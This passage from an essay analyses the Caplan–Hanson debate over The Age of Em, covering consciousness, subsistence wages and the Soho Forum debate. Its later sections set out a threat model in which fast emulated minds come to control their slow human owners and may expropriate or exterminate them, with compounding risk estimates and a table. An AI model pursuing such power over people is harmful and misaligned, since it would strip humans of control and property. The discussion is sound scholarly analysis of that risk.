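Other ways of counting favor one side or the other. Caplan called three of the seven passages he accepted "very vague, but ok", and he accepted another, about humans living as prosperous retirees, only on the condition that ems are docile. If only the four he didn't call vague count as correct, 83% of the 23 passages are wrong, which is close to his own figure. One of the supposed misreadings also looks like a fair objection, since Hanson did write that nations and cities "would merge" and Caplan objected that they wouldn't have time. But the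 two rejections about wealth also depend on ems being property, which leaves only four rejections that don't depend on how humans treat ems.

Those four are the most useful part of the exercise, because they test Hanson's reasoning on his own terms. Two concern cities. Caplan noted that telecommuting has done little to change where people live, and asked why virtual beings would need to be near each other. Hanson answers that distance matters more to fast minds, and he seems clearly right. A signal takes about a thousandth of a second to travel 100 kilometres through optical fibre and back, which is a second to an em running at a thousand times human speed. Ems who want to hold a normal conversation would have to live closer together than that.

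Caplan's objection about security was stronger. He asked why computer viruses couldn't plague ems as germs plague humans. Hanson replied that programmers can prove the core of some operating systems secure, but that shows only that safe computers are possible, and owners often run unsafe ones. Finally, Hanson expects innovation to come from many small improvements, as it mostly has in the past, while Caplan suspected that a workforce copied from so few people might break the pattern. Hanson said he had no idea what Caplan was thinking. Caplan may have meant that near-identical minds would tend to have the same small ideas.

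Five pages are a small sample, and a different five could easily have changed the score by twenty points. Caplan was also reporting his own beliefs, whereas Hanson had asked how well the forecasts matched academic consensus. Hanson complained that Caplan had cited no sources and hoped other economists would comment.

### Trained AI came first

Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. By 2024 neuroscientists had mapped the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring map is still far from a working copy that remembers and learns.

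Companies have trained AI systems that write software, answer customers and help with research, without copying anyone's brain. Several readers expected this in 2016. One commenter under Hanson's reply to Cowen expected brain scanning to "lose the race" with trained neural networks, because training already worked and scanning needed a new technology. A commenter under Farrell's post thought ordinary AI would leave little work for ems by the time they arrived.

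In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson argues that ems would still find work. He thinks it very unlikely that one team will suddenly invent a machine that can do everything. He expects AI to improve in small steps, leaving many tasks for ems whenever they arrive. Even if ems earned only 10% of world income at first, he says, his scenario would still be relevant. But many small steps by many companies can also add up to machines that do every job. Ems would then find work only if they were cheaper than trained AI at something, and Hanson's case for the book now depends on that.

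Cowen still expects a gentler change. Before the book appeared, he told a panel that smart machines would always complement human workers and that the transition would be long. Hanson wrote in *Tyler On Robots* that Cowen seemed to be dismissing ems. More recently, in *Human Life in a Post AGI World*, Cowen said that many jobs would still require humans even after AI matches human abilities, and that people would probably have more leisure, though he wasn't sure how soon.

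In some economic models, output explodes once machines replace all labour, but growth slows sharply if even one essential task still needs people. This is a formal version of Caplan's bottlenecks. Hanson has become less specific about the speed. In a later post, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he puts the next jump sometime in the next few centuries and says the economy may then double "every few months or faster".

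## Would it be a good world, and for whom?

Even if every forecast in the book is right, whether to welcome the ems' world depends on whether ems would feel anything. Caplan doubts they would. In a ten-point assessment on Econlib (2016), he asked why "mere simulations" would be conscious, and complained that Hanson's whole analysis assumes ems are as human as anyone else.

### Whose lives count

Hanson did not intend to judge whether the em world would be good. He writes in the introduction that others ask whether ems are conscious, while he wants to know how they would live. Wescott reports that Hanson considers the philosophy irrelevant. Caplan replied that an author with no view on the matter would have given half the book to biological humans, and estimated that they got about 2%. He also noted that Hanson calls ems the reader's "descendants", a word Caplan reserves for biological humans.

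Caplan is right that Hanson isn't neutral on whether ems are conscious, since Hanson writes in the introduction to *The Age of Em* that ems "think and feel like humans". But few of his forecasts depend on ems being conscious. An em with no inner life that behaved exactly like a person would take the same job and rent the same hardware. Consciousness does matter for claims about what being an em is like, such as the last line of Hanson's summary, that to most ems "it seems good to be an em".

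Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that these were complaints about language and emphasis. He said that "very little happens" to biological humans during the em era, so a book that gave them equal space would be very short. Caplan found this bizarre, because on Hanson's own account humans become fabulously rich and stop working almost overnight. On Econlib, he asked how happy humans would be, how many children they would have, and what would happen to status, party politics and religion.

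Some of these questions can't be answered over an era of only a year or two. Family sizes, for example, would barely change in that time. But a household whose members lose their jobs while their investments soar will notice within weeks. Economists have studied retirees and lottery winners for decades, so Hanson could have applied standard research here, as he did elsewhere.

### Two, five and 4.9

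On 13 June 2016, Caplan asked Hanson on Econlib to rate three things from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): the Earth as it is, the age of em as Hanson describes it, and an age of em that ends in human extinction within a calendar year. Hanson objected that he had written the book as an expert on facts, not values, but answered anyway. He took the questions to be about the value of the entire future, so he replaced the first with a future in which no AI ever appears and humans eventually die out naturally, which he rated 2. He gave 5 to reaching the em stage with a decent chance of going further, and 4.9 to the same outcome if biological humans died out a year later.

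The next day, Caplan wrote on Econlib (2016) that he had feared as much. He said that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that even an infinite population of ems would not make up for it. Hanson protested in the comments that a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is a "HUGE harm" if the future as a whole has huge value.

Both descriptions fit the numbers. A tenth of a point is 1% of the distance between the worst future and the best, which is an enormous loss if the future contains trillions of lives. It is also tiny next to the three points Hanson awards for reaching the em stage. If his scores work like expected values, a 90% chance of an em era in which humans survive is worth 4.70, and a 94% chance of one in which they die out within a year is worth 4.73. Hanson would then have to prefer the second gamble, which would appall Caplan.

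Hanson also said that Caplan's horror makes sense only to people who think moral value requires atoms with exactly eight protons (oxygen, which makes up most of the body's weight), and called this a "bizarrely numerological moral theory". This is a caricature, because a person who doesn't care which elements brains contain can still doubt that a computer model of a brain is conscious, on the grounds that a computer model of a storm makes nothing wet. The philosopher John Searle made that comparison famous, and Silas Barta, an Econlib reader, asked whether Caplan shared Searle's view and what he thought computers lacked.

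Peter Gerdes, another reader, argued against Caplan more carefully than Hanson did. Nobody minds artificial arms and legs, he wrote, so why mind replacing brain cells with chips that do the same job? If surgeons swapped the cells one at a time, the patient would go on talking and working as before, and it's hard to say at which cell the feelings would stop. But Gerdes specified that the chips would also generate the same experiences, which is what Caplan doubts.

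### Life on a subsistence wage

If ems are conscious, the quality of their lives matters a great deal, because Hanson expects many billions of them and perhaps trillions. Most would work for at least half their waking hours and earn barely enough to cover their costs. He argues that they need not be miserable. Virtual reality can spare them hunger, grime and sickness, most of their jobs would be at least modestly challenging, and they could have excellent entertainment and retire comfortably by running at a slower speed. Poverty would also carry less shame than today, because nearly everyone would be poor. Caplan replied that owners could bring back hunger and pain as threats.

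Hanson also reminds readers that almost all animals have lived near subsistence, as did almost all humans until a few hundred years ago and as a billion people do now. Caplan asked on Econlib whether this would comfort the parents of a middle-class American child destined to earn a near-subsistence wage. He thought they would feel worse, and he is surely right. The comparison also doesn't help Hanson's case, because poor people in the past often went hungry and lost children to disease, and Hanson's reasons for optimism about ems are all ways in which ems would differ from those people.

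Hanson replied that "worth remembering" doesn't mean "don't worry", and that it wasn't his job to make readers like the age of em. Caplan called this a motte-and-bailey, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. By Caplan's account, Hanson portrays the em era favourably, responds to objections by saying he is only describing the future, and resumes his advocacy a few days later. Caplan had already written on Econlib, on the book's release day, that Hanson suffers from "sweet grapes", meaning he tries to convince readers they'll like the future once they have it.

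This has some merit. On the book's website, where he is trying to sell copies, Hanson repeats the line that it seems good to be an em. But he also calls his scenario "troubling" in the introduction, and a forecaster can predict that ems will like their lives without recommending that anyone create them.

A bigger problem is that an em's opinion of its life may be weak evidence of how good that life is. Employers would copy people who love work, so contentment would be common whatever the conditions. Ems would also remember more leisure than they typically get. Suppose one em takes a 100-hour holiday and then splits into 1,000 spurs, who each work for five hours and end. All 1,000 remember a long, recent holiday, but only 2% of all the hours lived were leisure. Hanson acknowledges that most ems would work hard most of the time while remembering much recent leisure. Anyone who judges a life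 by how it feels hour by hour should give little weight to those memories.

### Shareholders with very fast employees

Caplan had mocked the word "marginalized" with his example of General Motors' shareholders, and he made the same complaint about Hanson's talk of robots "dominating the world". He wrote that, in plain English, robots would dominate humans no more than rank-and-file workers dominate shareholders.

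Hanson answered this well in the comments, though he was replying to a reader who assumed that humans would control the ems. He wrote that control isn't always easy and asked the reader to consider how much control stockholders have over public firms today. Managers know far more about a company than its owners do, and in the em era the human owners would also be far slower than their em managers. Today's shareholders can go to courts run by other humans, but humans in the em era would probably depend on ems to enforce their property rights.

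### The risk of extinction

Hanson hopes that ems will be reluctant to rob or exterminate humans if the two share the same institutions. Workers today don't kill retirees and take their savings, because doing so would threaten the legal and financial systems that everyone relies on, and because many workers have personal ties to retirees. Ems won't grow up to be biological humans, but they will retire to slow speeds, and slow ems would be vulnerable in much the same way.

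Caplan objected that ems would have a great many chances to change their minds. Millennia pass for them in one human year, so even if each generation has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, he put the chance per human year at around 40%. The formula is:

P = 1 − (1 − r)^n

Here P is the chance that it happens at least once, r is the risk in each generation, and n is the number of generations. With r at 0.5% and n at 100, P is 39%, which matches Caplan's figure. But a typical em experiences only a thousand years in one calendar year. That is 40 generations of 25 years, which lowers P to 18%.

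Hanson estimates the typical speed only to within a factor of four, and Caplan simply stipulated the 0.5%. The result changes a lot with either number:

| Typical em speed | Generations per calendar year | Yearly risk if r = 0.1% | Yearly risk if r = 0.5% | Yearly risk if r = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 times human | 10 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1,000 times human | 40 | 4% | 18% | 33% |
| 2,500 times human | 100 | 10% | 39% | 63% |
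| 4,000 times human | 160 | 15% | 55% | 80% |

Caplan also treats the risk in each generation as independent. The danger may depend instead on something that stays the same throughout, such as how well em law protects humans. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it protects them completely, and a 10% chance that it is so weak that each generation has a 5% chance of attacking. The average risk for the first generation is still 0.5%, but the total over 40 generations is about 9% instead of 18%, and it can never rise above 10%.

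The risk could also grow with time, as Caplan expected. He thought that within a few em generations, ems would have their own identity and social network, while humans would still be rich, few and economically useless. He thought this was likely to lead to conflict, and plausibly to genocide. Slower economic growth would not remove the danger. If the em era lasted 12 years instead of one, typical ems would go through 480 generations, and a constant 0.5% risk per generation would compound to 91%, although humans would have more time to defend themselves.

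Hanson replied that Caplan had read him as offering more reassurance than he could, and that "a reasonable hope" is not a guarantee. He didn't dispute the arithmetic. He added that even if humans survived the em era, he could say little about what came next. Caplan answered, "Never mind 'guarantees'". He said his own argument implied that ems would probably wipe out biological humans within a year, and he asked Hanson what was wrong with it.

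Caplan overstated his own result. A 40% chance is less than 50%, and his original 0.5% was the risk that ems would take humans' property, which they could do without killing everyone. Still, Hanson should have given him a better answer, because even an 18% risk is alarming for people whom Hanson describes as comfortably retired.

### The Soho Forum debate

Hanson gave a number in October at the Soho Forum, where he and Caplan debated whether robots will "eventually dominate the world" and end human wages.

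Caplan wrote afterwards on Econlib (2016) that Hanson had surprised him by retreating to a very weak sense of "dominate". Merriam-Webster's definitions include controlling something, being its most important part, and being much more successful than others in a competition. Hanson chose something like "most important part". He accepted that tractors already dominate agriculture in this sense, but denied that Mark Zuckerberg dominates Facebook. The Zuckerberg example is odd, because Zuckerberg held a majority of Facebook's shareholder votes.

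But Hanson's use of "dominate" was close to what he had said in June, when he explained that his audiences minded humans no longer being at the centre of the action. Caplan's use had shifted. In June he said robots would not dominate humans in any ordinary sense, but in October he said the robots in the book dominate by all three definitions. He could defend this change because in June he had distinguished between the scenario as Hanson describes it, which humans would enjoy, and as Caplan thinks it would actually unfold, which would horrify them.

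Caplan also reported that Hanson had eventually admitted to a 30% chance that ems would exterminate mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson wasn't sure what he had actually said, but he wrote in the comments that he had "intended to say at most, not at least." Caplan thought the figure was in line with his own argument, but a ceiling of 30% is below Caplan's 40% and is compatible with a risk of 1%.

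Hanson and Caplan also returned to the question of which people employers would copy. According to Skenazy's (2016) column *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?*, Hanson expected employers to want the most brilliant workers, even if they were cutthroat. In the version that the Mamaroneck Review ran as *What happens when the robots take over?*, Caplan answers that em makers could choose from seven billion people, while a normal employer has five candidates. One version attributes to Hanson the suggestion that the first five generations of robots might spare humans out of lingering affection, while the other attributes it to Caplan, describing Hanson's scenario. Removing those five generations from 40 would only lower the 18% risk to 16%.

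Hanson asked what humans could do that computers never would. Mark Bahner, a reader who watched the video Caplan posted on Econlib, reported that Caplan's answer was coming up with an original argument and original music, but AI systems now do both.

The audience voted before and after the debate, and Skenazy reports that equal numbers switched from no to yes and from yes to no. The Soho Forum's moderator, Gene Epstein, explains in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results* that the side that gains more votes wins. People can also start out undecided, and Skenazy gives no figures for them, so the equal switching does not show who won. Knowing the winner would not have settled much anyway. Caplan later wrote on Econlib that this voting method is deeply flawed, and credited Hanson with the observation that debaters who defend unpopular positions tend to win because they have more votes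 to gain.

### Caplan's verdict, and the fear of competition

Caplan's opinion of the em era depends on what kind of minds people copy. He thinks humans will stay in charge of business and politics and enjoy immense prosperity if ems are docile, but that ems who are psychologically like ordinary people will probably do terrible things to the first humans who meet them. He expects docile ems, so he wrote in June that he hoped the age of em would come.

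This optimistic conclusion also requires ems to feel nothing. Caplan concedes that if they are conscious, their lives will be "hard, if not hellish". Docility would not change that, since a person can obey without complaint and still suffer. With a trillion ems, even a 1% chance that they are conscious means an expected ten billion conscious workers, more than the number of biological humans alive today. Caplan therefore needs to be extremely confident that simulations are not conscious, and asking why they would be gives little support for that confidence.

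Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that he was "honestly surprised" to find that Caplan, a libertarian economist, had such a dark view of competition. As Hanson understood it, Caplan thinks competition tends to turn workers into docile slaves, and only strong moral feelings or a shortage of substitutes for human workers prevent this. Hanson was used to hearing similar fears about future competition from non-economists, such as the blogger Scott Alexander, who worries that competitive pressure will eventually crush art, love and everything else people value.

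Hanson makes Caplan's position sound stranger than it is. Libertarians defend markets in which people can refuse a bad offer, which slaves cannot do. A libertarian can favour free labour markets and still expect firms to profit from slavery wherever the law allows it. Hanson also wrote that Caplan sees competition as tending to "devolve into hell", but an economy full of docile ems is hell only if ems can suffer, and Caplan doubts that they can.
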